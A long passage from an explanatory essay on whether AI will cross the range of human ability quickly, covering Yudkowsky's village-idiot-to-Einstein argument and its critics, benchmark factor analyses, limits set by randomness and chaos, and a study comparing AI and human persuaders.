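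When the essay first appeared, a reader pointed out that the village idiot might be close to Einstein in design but far from him in what he could accomplish. Yudkowsky agreed that design and accomplishment were different scales but doubted that they diverged much. He imagined a virus that killed enough clever people to move the whole curve of ability down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, he argued, because universities would train people who in our world would have managed a McDonald's. His example is a good reason not to judge ability by job title, but it doesn't show that the new physicists would discover as much as the old ones.

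### Rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejects the third step. She accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this is much evidence of how hard it is to design a better one. The cleverest people may have the same brain design as everyone else and just be better examples of it.

She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look much alike. Some can reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A motor enthusiast is building a car, which is not yet as fast as the slowest one in the yard. Since all the cars are so similar, he reasons that once his reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be going hundreds.

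The enthusiast's mistake is easy to see if the slowest rocket car has a broken fuel tank. A mechanic can repair it quickly because somebody has already designed everything else that a fast car needs. The enthusiast's car is slow because he doesn't yet know how to build a faster one. In Grace's comparison, the repair takes an afternoon of tinkering and the enthusiast's task takes two centuries of work. In the same way, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has a brain that contains nearly all of the design of a brilliant one, while a machine that performs no better may contain hardly any of it.

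Grace also compares dead brains with living ones, and AI Impacts makes a similar comparison with brain-dead people. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the most important thing, the movement of electrical signals. Grace replied that this was her point, since two brains can have similar structures but differ in whatever makes them think.

### Why people would differ anyway

The other half of Grace's reply explains where the spread in human ability might come from. Every generation introduces new harmful mutations and natural selection slowly removes them. The number in circulation settles where the two processes balance. In the simplest model of population genetics, if a harmful version of a gene arises at rate μ per generation and costs each carrier a fraction s of their expected offspring, its share of all copies of that gene settles at about

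μ ÷ s.

If a gene mutates into a harmful version at a rate of one in 100,000 per generation, and that version reduces its carriers' expected number of children by one in 1,000, then 1% of copies of the gene will be harmful. If 10,000 genes that affect the brain behave like this, the average person, with two copies of each, carries about 200 harmful versions. Chance alone would give most people between about 170 and 230, and those with fewer would tend to think better.

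The formula does not depend on how difficult the brain was to design. We would see a spread of ability whether the next improvement to the design was trivial or almost impossible, so we can't infer from the spread which it is. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random piece of a machine can make it worse, but adding a random piece will not usually make it better.

Grace admits that the spread of human ability would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer person. Knowing more about the causes of the spread could also help. For example, AI Impacts says that if brains that use more energy on thinking turned out to be much cleverer, that would suggest that making a machine bigger would improve it a lot. Without such evidence, the reply removes a reason to expect a fast crossing without showing that a slow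 one is likely.

The commenter who had raised the objection about dead brains also asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to build, and it would be strange for engineers to have a good design but only broken examples of it. This answer has held up less well than the rest. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had largely the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but it was far more capable and had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In that sense, GPT-2 was a weak example of a design capable of much more. Building GPT-3 still took much more than a quick adjustment, because a network of that size needs an enormous amount of computing power.

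*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a LessWrong post by Towards Keeperhood (2024), argues that Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved much more. His brain did not need three times as much training as a normal physics professor's. On this argument, a small change has a large effect in some designs, and an AI near Einstein's level might have one of them.

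Einstein shows that such changes exist in the human brain, but not that they are easy to find. Chance produced one Einstein among the fewer than two billion people alive when he did his best work. A company that can afford to train only a few of its largest models a year cannot try that many variations, though once it finds a good one it can make as many copies as it likes.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the evidence

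Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) used the sudden success of Go programs as evidence that AI would cross the human range quickly. He later read AI Impacts' figures, which showed that programs had taken decades to cross that range in chess and other games. He found both the drawing and the figures convincing, and in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) he looked for a theory that could explain both.

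The mutations Grace describes can explain why the average person falls short of Einstein, but he thought they did not resolve the main puzzle. The difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein, so a program should spend very little of its development between average and Einstein-level ability.

Perhaps, then, most people use only a small part of their brain's power when they play chess. A brain solves complicated equations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one in the game, and it manages only a couple of operations a second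 despite the computer's power. A bad chess player may be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has learned to use much more of its power, so two nearly identical brains could play at very different levels.

Driving is a problem for this theory. Driving relies on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do. But as Alexander understood it in 2017, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the level of the worst human drivers and that of the best.

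He also considered that a machine's overall score might hide very uneven abilities. Self-driving cars in 2017 had faster reflexes than any human driver and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. Their average might fall within the human range even if hardly any single ability did. Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average landed in the human range so often. One of his commenters suggested that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance of winning, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

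His final theory is that the drawing is wrong and the human range is immense. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points would be gaining four points a year. At that pace it would reach the village idiot after another seven and a half years, and Einstein thirty-seven and a half years after that.

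These numbers are made up, and the real measurements that Alexander found for comparison are weak evidence. One is the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Which gap is larger depends on whether we compare ratios or differences. The chimpanzee's score is five times the mouse's and the human's is only three times the chimpanzee's, but the chimpanzee is 2 points above the mouse and the human is 5 points above the chimpanzee.

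The other measurement is brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men. Chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The smallest human brain in the sample was at least 550 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's, which is not much more than the 450 between the smallest and largest human brains. Alexander calls brain size a very weak guide to intelligence. He adds that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, so the true spread in ability could be wider.

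If the human range is immense, a machine that improves at a steady pace will take a long time to cross it. But Scott Alexander points out on Slate Star Codex that evolution would have had to produce that range in a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. In the same way, a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. AI could then improve fast enough to cross even a wide range quickly. Alexander noted that this did not match AI at the time, when every improvement to a chess program took a lot of work.

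### How wide is the human range?

His last theory depends on people differing enormously in ability, and there is some evidence that they do. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by the physicist William Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Some programmers are supposedly ten times as productive as others, though this is disputed. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. All these people were good enough to enter their field, so the range across the whole population is probably wider.

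People who think the range of human ability is narrow prefer evidence from abilities with natural units. In the 1930s, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the highest and lowest performers in a thousand on many abilities, including running. The best often did only two or three times as well as the worst. AI Impacts gives similar figures for running. The fastest people are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

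These findings can both be right, because a piece of work often depends on several abilities at once. Suppose that publishing good research takes six abilities, such as choosing a problem and persisting with it, and that output is proportional to each of them. A researcher who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at all six will produce

1.5⁶ ≈ 11 times as much.

Output can then vary elevenfold even if each underlying ability varies only a little. A modest improvement in each ability could therefore raise a machine's output from that of a mediocre researcher to that of an excellent one, but a single ability that lagged far behind would keep its output low.

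Both sides have used arguments that don't work. Ratios of IQ scores can't show that the range of human ability is narrow, because they depend on the number of points test makers chose for the standard deviation. Some defenders of the narrow range argue that the cleverest person alive should be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, which at 15 points each gives an IQ of 196, or roughly twice the average of 100. If test makers had chosen 50 points, the same person would have an IQ of 420 and would seem to be four times as clever as average. An example from the very top of the range can't show that the range is wide, either. Some defenders of the wide range argue that an average person could not have invented general relativity before 1920, but almost nobody could have, and that would be true however narrow the range was.

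A test that people and animals can both take gives a fairer comparison. In a 1960s experiment, psychologists counted how many attempts different subjects needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set.

| Subjects | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged four to six | 760 |
| Best human group | 138 |

The children needed 550 fewer attempts than the chimpanzees, and the best human group needed 622 fewer than the children. The children therefore learned about 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees, and the best group learned 5.5 times as fast as the children. This result does not support a drawing in which the human range is tiny compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, but it comes from a single old experiment, and small children are a poor substitute for the least able adults.

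Training also widens the measured range of human ability. A thousand years ago most people could not read or do arithmetic, though their brains were much like ours. Much of the gap between a chess champion and an average person likewise comes from years of practice. A program can play millions of games against itself, so it may not need the decades a person takes to close that gap.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

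In 2025 a social media user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the drawing had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he said that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the matter, and that AI had covered the distance in less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released by OpenAI in 2024, which would make the time shorter still.

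Five years is short compared with the forty that chess took, but "fast" used to mean much less time. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a jump to far beyond human ability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". That forecast covered a larger rise in ability and relied partly on recursive self-improvement, so it is not a direct prediction of how long AI would take to go from ordinary to exceptional human ability.

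The 7% is also a share of time, which is a poor measure of distance when effort is growing. If the resources going into AI double every year, the last five years account for about 97% of all the resources ever used. A stretch that took 7% of the time could then have taken nearly all the effort, whereas the third step of the argument was that most of the effort would be over by the time a machine reached the level of the village idiot.

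Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about what he had conceded. One had long considered the drawing his most obvious mistake. Another objected that it had only ever been about the space above Einstein, which recent AI provides no evidence about, and the first reader apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told the first reader that he didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky was admitting a mistake about how long AI would take to get from one apparent level to the other.

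Others thought the concession came too soon. One wrote that the best available language model barely reasoned at the end of 2024, and that eight months later two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The same writer thought the drawing would look fairly accurate if AI reached Einstein's level within another couple of years. People also disagreed about the lower end of the range. One reader, who asked whether AI could yet replace the worst professionals, thought it probably could in therapy and tutoring, but not in many jobs that involve long projects.

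Others held that current models don't test the claim. Some said the models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge, and others that they slowed down near the human level because they learn from human writing. A machine that thought more like people do might still go from the village idiot to Einstein in days. On this view, the evidence so far doesn't count against the prediction, but the olympiad results can't support it either.

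One reader thought the axis label, "intelligence", had aged worse than any other part of the picture. By then a single model could know far more than Einstein and still fail at things the village idiot does easily. Such a model has no single place on the line, so there is no single date on which it passes either man.

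## The case that intelligence is many abilities that rise at different speeds

Yudkowsky's line and Alexander's wider version of it both put intelligence on a single scale. People who think intelligence consists of many separate abilities reject that scale and expect machines to overtake humans at one ability after another over many years.

### Against ranking minds on a line

The technology writer Kevin Kelly set out a popular version of this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on his blog The Technium. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each animal combines strong abilities with weak ones. A squirrel, he says, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in most other ways. Similarly, a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and nothing else. Kelly expects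 engineers to invent kinds of thinking that no animal has, just as they invented aeroplanes that fly without flapping. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight each one and choose a formula for combining them. People can reasonably disagree about each choice, and equally plausible models will give the same system very different scores. It isn't even clear which tasks belong on the list. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to count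 it toward the same quantity as solving word puzzles.

This argument proves less than Kelly claims. The weights affect which of two minds ranks higher only when each is better than the other at something, so a machine that was better than people at every task would rank higher under any weights. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense mostly avoids the problem, because it means outperforming people in nearly every domain. The argument is much stronger for the period before that, when machines are ahead on some tasks and behind on others, and it undermines any graph that shows "the intelligence of AI" rising through the human level.

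A system is jagged if it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others that seem no harder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such a system a "strange intelligence". An image classifier may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid. So neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant exam result proves whether a system has general intelligence.

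They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture. This claim is harder to defend. A different architecture explains why a machine's weakest abilities are not the same as ours, but those abilities could still rise above the human level. A machine that was a thousand times better than people at one task and twice as good at another would have a very uneven profile, but people would have no advantage at either task.

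### Progress through many tools

If intelligence has many parts, someone has to improve each of them. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that technology has always advanced this way. Engineers build each new tool with an enormous collection of older ones, he writes, and human ingenuity is only one component of that system. He borrows the example of Intel from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses its own chips to design faster ones, which then run better design software, but its growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding expects that if a million times as many programmers suddenly set to work on AI, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson similarly expected progress to come from many modest insights spread across many organisations.

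Vinding separates the ability to think from the ability to get things done. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. They could improve those machines sooner, but meanwhile they would depend on the existing ones. In his view, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Vinding applies the same reasoning to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with less than 24 hours of practice at each. He notes that those hours came after decades of work on hardware and years of work on the algorithm. In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 against an existing program and drew the other 72, so it was clearly but not vastly better. This is a fair correction to the claim that AlphaZero made the leap in a day.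 But AlphaZero is also awkward for the factorised view, because one learning method produced all three abilities.

A reader of *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post that replies to Kelly, argued that the speed of AI progress depends on how intelligence works. If it comes from one simple, general algorithm, a machine might go suddenly from unintelligent to intelligent when somebody finds that algorithm. If a mind is a complicated combination of specialised parts, engineers will improve the parts separately, and each new system will be slightly more capable than the last.

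### Do gains in one ability cost another?

Kelly gives another reason to doubt that one machine will ever be best at everything. Engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, he writes, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel similarly compared mental abilities to sliders, where pushing one up usually pulls others down. He appealed to the "no free lunch" principle, whose name comes from mathematics, where David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

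The theorem is true, but nearly all possible problems are random noise that nobody wants to solve. A machine can be better than people at every problem that matters to them, as long as it is worse on the noise. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that brains evolved to keep an animal alive and popular with its group, so an engineer could leave out much of what brains do without losing anything useful for science or technology.

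The post also argues that Hoel is wrong about people. Someone who is good at one kind of thinking tends to be good at others, which is the opposite of what his sliders predict. Savants seem to support him because they have an extraordinary skill alongside a disability, but some function very well in general, which should not happen if the laws of thought required a sacrifice for every gain.

Where two ways of thinking interfere with each other, a machine could switch one off, which people mostly can't do. A computer can also store a chess program and a translation program on the same disk without making either worse. It needs only the extra storage and a way to decide which program to run, whereas a squirrel has to feed the brain tissue behind each of its abilities all winter. A single neural network does face trade-offs, because training it on a new task can overwrite what it learned before.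 Developers can often avoid this by making the network larger or by training it on the old and new tasks together.

So the trade-offs Kelly describes probably don't prevent one machine from being best at everything. But putting two programs on one disk doesn't create a mind that can use both skills on a single problem, and somebody has to write each program first. Progress would therefore still be about as slow as the factorised view implies, unless one advance can improve many abilities at once.

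### Why it matters how abilities combine

Suppose that some abilities race ahead while others stay behind. How useful the machine is then depends on how a job combines them. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a job that uses ten equally weighted abilities, and set each of them at 1 for a person. In a machine, nine abilities rise a hundredfold and the tenth stays at the human level. Four ways of combining them give very different results:

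- arithmetic mean: (9 × 100 + 1) ÷ 10 ≈ 90
- geometric mean: (100⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 63
- serial work: 10 ÷ (9 × 0.01 + 1) ≈ 9
- strict weakest link: 1

The arithmetic mean suits a business that sells ten unrelated services of equal value, such as translation, illustration and bookkeeping. Poor bookkeeping doesn't spoil the translations, so the business can add up what it earns from each.

The geometric mean suits work in which every ability affects the value of the whole, but strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. In a written report, for example, good research and clear writing can each partly make up for a lack of the other. The geometric mean multiplies the abilities together, as the earlier calculation of a researcher's output did with six abilities, but it then takes the tenth root of the product. This keeps the result on the same scale as the abilities, so if all ten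 rise a hundredfold, the mean does too.

In serial work, each step has to finish before the next can start. A person needs ten hours for a job with ten one-hour steps. A machine that does nine of the steps in 36 seconds each but still needs an hour for the last takes 1.09 hours. Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law. It applies to much of science, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress requires only more thinking.

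Cases where the weakest part alone determines the result are rarer. One is a convoy that stays together, which can travel only as fast as its slowest ship. Another is a house with one unlocked window, which a burglar can enter however good the other locks are.

The rules also disagree about which improvements are worth making.

| Rule | Nine abilities at 100, one at 1 | Nine at 1,000, one at 1 | Nine at 100, one at 2 |
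|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90.1 | 900.1 | 90.2 |
| Geometric mean | 63.1 | 501.2 | 67.6 |
| Serial work | 9.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Strict weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Making the nine fast abilities another ten times better helps a great deal under the first two rules and hardly at all under the others. Doubling the slow ability barely changes the arithmetic mean but nearly doubles the speed of serial work. People who agree about all ten abilities may still disagree about whether such an uneven machine will transform the economy or disappoint, because they have different jobs in mind.

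People can also reorganise a job when some of its steps become easier. For example, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions let companies test only drugs that work, they would get about ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, though no trial would be any shorter. If a machine's weakest ability is below the human level, an employer can give the step that needs it to a person, and the whole job will then go at that person's pace.

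### Do AI abilities move together?

If each ability needs its own separate work, a model that is good at one thing should not reliably be good at others. Psychologists test this kind of claim with factor analysis, a method developed by Charles Spearman's successors. Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lay behind them all. In factor analysis, a researcher gives the same tests to many subjects, calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, and works out how few underlying quantities, called factors, can account for the pattern. With language models, the subjects are the models and the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

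The size of the largest factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the largest component (a close relative of a factor) accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K.

The largest principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 77% on five tests that correlate at 0.71. In people's test scores, it typically explains 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

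*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), an early study of 29 language models on 27 tasks, supported the view that intelligence is many abilities. It found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. But the three were moderately correlated, and studies with more models have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor and a weaker one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. They suspected that the general factor measures achievement (what a model has learned) more than intelligence. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports one dominant component even on Danish-language tests.

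*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor across ten widely cited benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis completed in 2025, used 19 sets of puzzles on subjects such as sarcasm, logic and the shapes drawn by a piece of code.

| Work | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
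|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor: 66% |
| *Danoliteracy* | not given here | 8 | first component: 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor: 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | largest of five factors: 72% of the shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component: 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

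The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and tests. But the results all indicate that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and more consistently than people do on mental tests.

Kearns doubts that the dominant factor is an ability. He thinks it mostly reflects model size, since models with more parameters do better on nearly everything. When he included size in his analysis, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. His evidence is suggestive, but size accounted for less than half of the differences between models on the original factor. Whether the factor is an ability or size also matters little for forecasting speed. If making a model larger improves most of its scores, then one kind of advance lifts many abilities together, which the factorised view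 denies.

Krakauer considers whether the passage of time could explain the correlations instead. A phone's camera, screen and battery have all improved over time, so they would correlate strongly across phone models even though separate teams of engineers worked on each. Benchmark scores could rise together for the same reason. Krakauer therefore calculated how far each of 19 models was above or below the score expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive. A model that scored higher than expected for its release date in mathematics usually did so in programming and science too. This is better evidence of a common cause than the 90% figure, though it could partly reflect rich companies that spend heavily on everything.

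Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as companies specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. With only seven models in each group, the difference is weak evidence. Some of the later models also scored close to full marks on the easier tests, which leaves little variation to correlate. When he compared his results with randomly shuffled data, he could not confirm a second factor in any period.

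Krakauer also bases his case for specialisation on the correlations that remain between tests after he removes the common factor. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. This would support Kelly's trade-offs, but the arithmetic produces nearly the same average without any trade-offs. All five tests contribute almost equally to the common factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests that vary equally, the average correlation would be −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25 even if gaining one ability never weakened another.

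### Moving together is different from being level

A strong common factor shows that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but not how any model compares with people. A small invented example illustrates this.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 10 |
| Second model | 75 | 15 |
| Third model | 90 | 20 |
| Average person | 50 | 95 |

The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains 100% of the variation. Yet every model scores above the average person on test A and far below the average person on test B. The analysis can't show this because it includes no human scores and rescales each test so that the average model scores 0 and the spread of scores is the same on every test.

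Rescaling also hides differences in speed. Each new model gains 15 points on test A but only 5 on test B, and at that pace the models would need 15 more generations to match the average person on B. In real data, Krakauer found that scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on a test of general knowledge and by about 34 on competition mathematics, although both tests load on the same factor. Abilities can therefore share a common factor and still cross the human range many years apart.

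The result depends on the choice of tests too. If every model fails a test completely, or every model gets full marks, the scores don't vary and the test can't contribute to any factor. Researchers also tend to leave out abilities that are hard to test with written questions, such as using hands, and the ten benchmarks with a 75% factor don't measure those.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such gaps in ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, using three tests that psychologists give to people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing item in a pattern. People got 81% right when the patterns were pictures, but a small group of volunteers got about 44% when the patterns were text. The models did better with text than with pictures, and the best models matched or beat the volunteers on text.

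In another of the tests, the subject opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The researchers gave the models a full record of their earlier moves, so they had nothing to memorise. Several models still scored close to zero on the harder picture version, where people without any record scored 0.88 out of 1. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information to the pictures. The models had trouble using the information they were given, unlike people, whose difficulty was remembering the state of the game.

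Only nine to eleven people took each of the researchers' own tests, and newer models may have closed some of these gaps. But the results show how a common factor and a jagged profile can coexist. Across the ten models, the average score on the three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, but the correlation was 0.09 for the picture version of Raven's matrices alone.

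## The case that many tasks leave little room above the best humans

A machine could overtake people at every ability and still be only slightly better at most of them. How far it can surpass the best human depends partly on the task, and at some tasks good performers are already close to the best possible result.

### Where there is little left to gain

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects to the argument that AI threatens human survival partly on the grounds that many tasks leave little room above the best humans. The classic example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where a careful player never loses, so even a perfect machine can only draw against one. She also gives the example of forks. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, a machine might improve them much faster than human designers do, but a perfect fork would still be only about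 5% better than existing ones.

Grace thinks other tasks have plenty of room. Some work is worth twice as much when someone does it twice as fast, and only thinking time limits its speed. In other work, people rely on mental abilities suited to a different purpose. Grace says she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. Contests are harder to classify. A better lawyer can always beat a worse one, but if prosecutors and defendants both get brilliant AI lawyers, the verdicts may be much the same as before. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

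In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines dominate chess because people think slowly, and that speed rarely matters so much in real-world work. Many other tasks, they say, have partly random outcomes, which leaves an "irreducible error", and skilled people are already near the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, so the limit they describe comes from the tasks themselves.

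The word "meaningfully" matters because Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right even if AI beat the best forecasters in every contest by a small margin. In the same way, a runner who is 1% faster than everyone else over 1,500 metres will win nearly every race, but by only about two seconds.

### Randomness

The Brier score shows how randomness creates a ceiling. The most common version is half the one Sotala uses, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 and perfect foresight scores 0. Suppose that an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's average score is

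p × (1 − p) + (p − q)².

The second part is the forecaster's own error, and it disappears when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper score, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The first part remains however skilled the forecaster is. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 60% averages 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse.

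Football forecasting may be close to this kind of limit. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 matches. The best model score in a comparison with bookmakers was 0.497, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview two hours before kick-off. The bookmakers' final odds scored 0.498. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives each of the three possible results the same chance scores 0.667. The near-tie doesn't prove that both had reached the limit, since they could have lacked the same information. A model that looked up the odds could also have matched the bookmakers by repeating them.

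Randomness depends on what the forecaster knows. A shuffled pack of cards is unpredictable to the players but not to someone who filmed the shuffle. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, gives a less extreme example. The company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. Most human forecasters would not have checked these sources, so the outcomes would have seemed more random to them than they were.

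### Chaos

A system can also be hard to predict without being random. If it is chaotic, tiny differences in its starting conditions grow until they dominate the result. The weather is the standard example, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can.

Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. This is a round number for illustration. If the first measurements are wrong by an amount e, the error after t days is

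e × 2^(t/2).

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit L, which happens after

t = 2 × log₂(L ÷ e) days.

Making measurements ten times better divides e by ten, which adds 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days, no matter how good they were before.

| Improvement in measurements | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 100 times | 13.3 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
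| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |

The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that weather forecasts become random at about 15 days. Unlike the physical limits on computation, this limit would apply even to a computer with unlimited processing power, because more computation can't replace a measurement that nobody took.

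Chaos limits some kinds of knowledge more than others. Nobody can forecast London's weather on a particular day next July, but anyone can predict that the month will be warmer than January. People can also handle many things they can't predict. A pilot doesn't know which gusts will hit the plane during landing, but lands safely by correcting for each one as it comes. A machine with faster reactions could do better at this even if it were no better at forecasting gusts.

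### Persuasion

Opinions are hard to change, so persuasion is plausibly a task with little room above the best humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

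The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points relative to that group. The systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points of opinion moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
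| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The humans were highly skilled and had good reason to try hard. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 entrants, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters, who included four world champions and eleven continental champions, chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

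The champion debaters moved opinion by 3.6 points more than random workers did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI's lead over the debaters was therefore larger than the debaters' lead over ordinary people. The most persuasive human, a debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 fewer than the AI in the same experiments.

However, almost all of that lead seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be chance. When the researchers then made the AI write at about the same length and speed as a debater, the difference between it and the coached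 debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

That tie gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since a champion debater may be about as persuasive as current AI in a short message typed at human speed. But they argued more generally that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and a persuader who can make 37 factual claims in a conversation has a large advantage over one who can make a dozen. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, so the AI's advantage didn't come simply from making more accurate claims.

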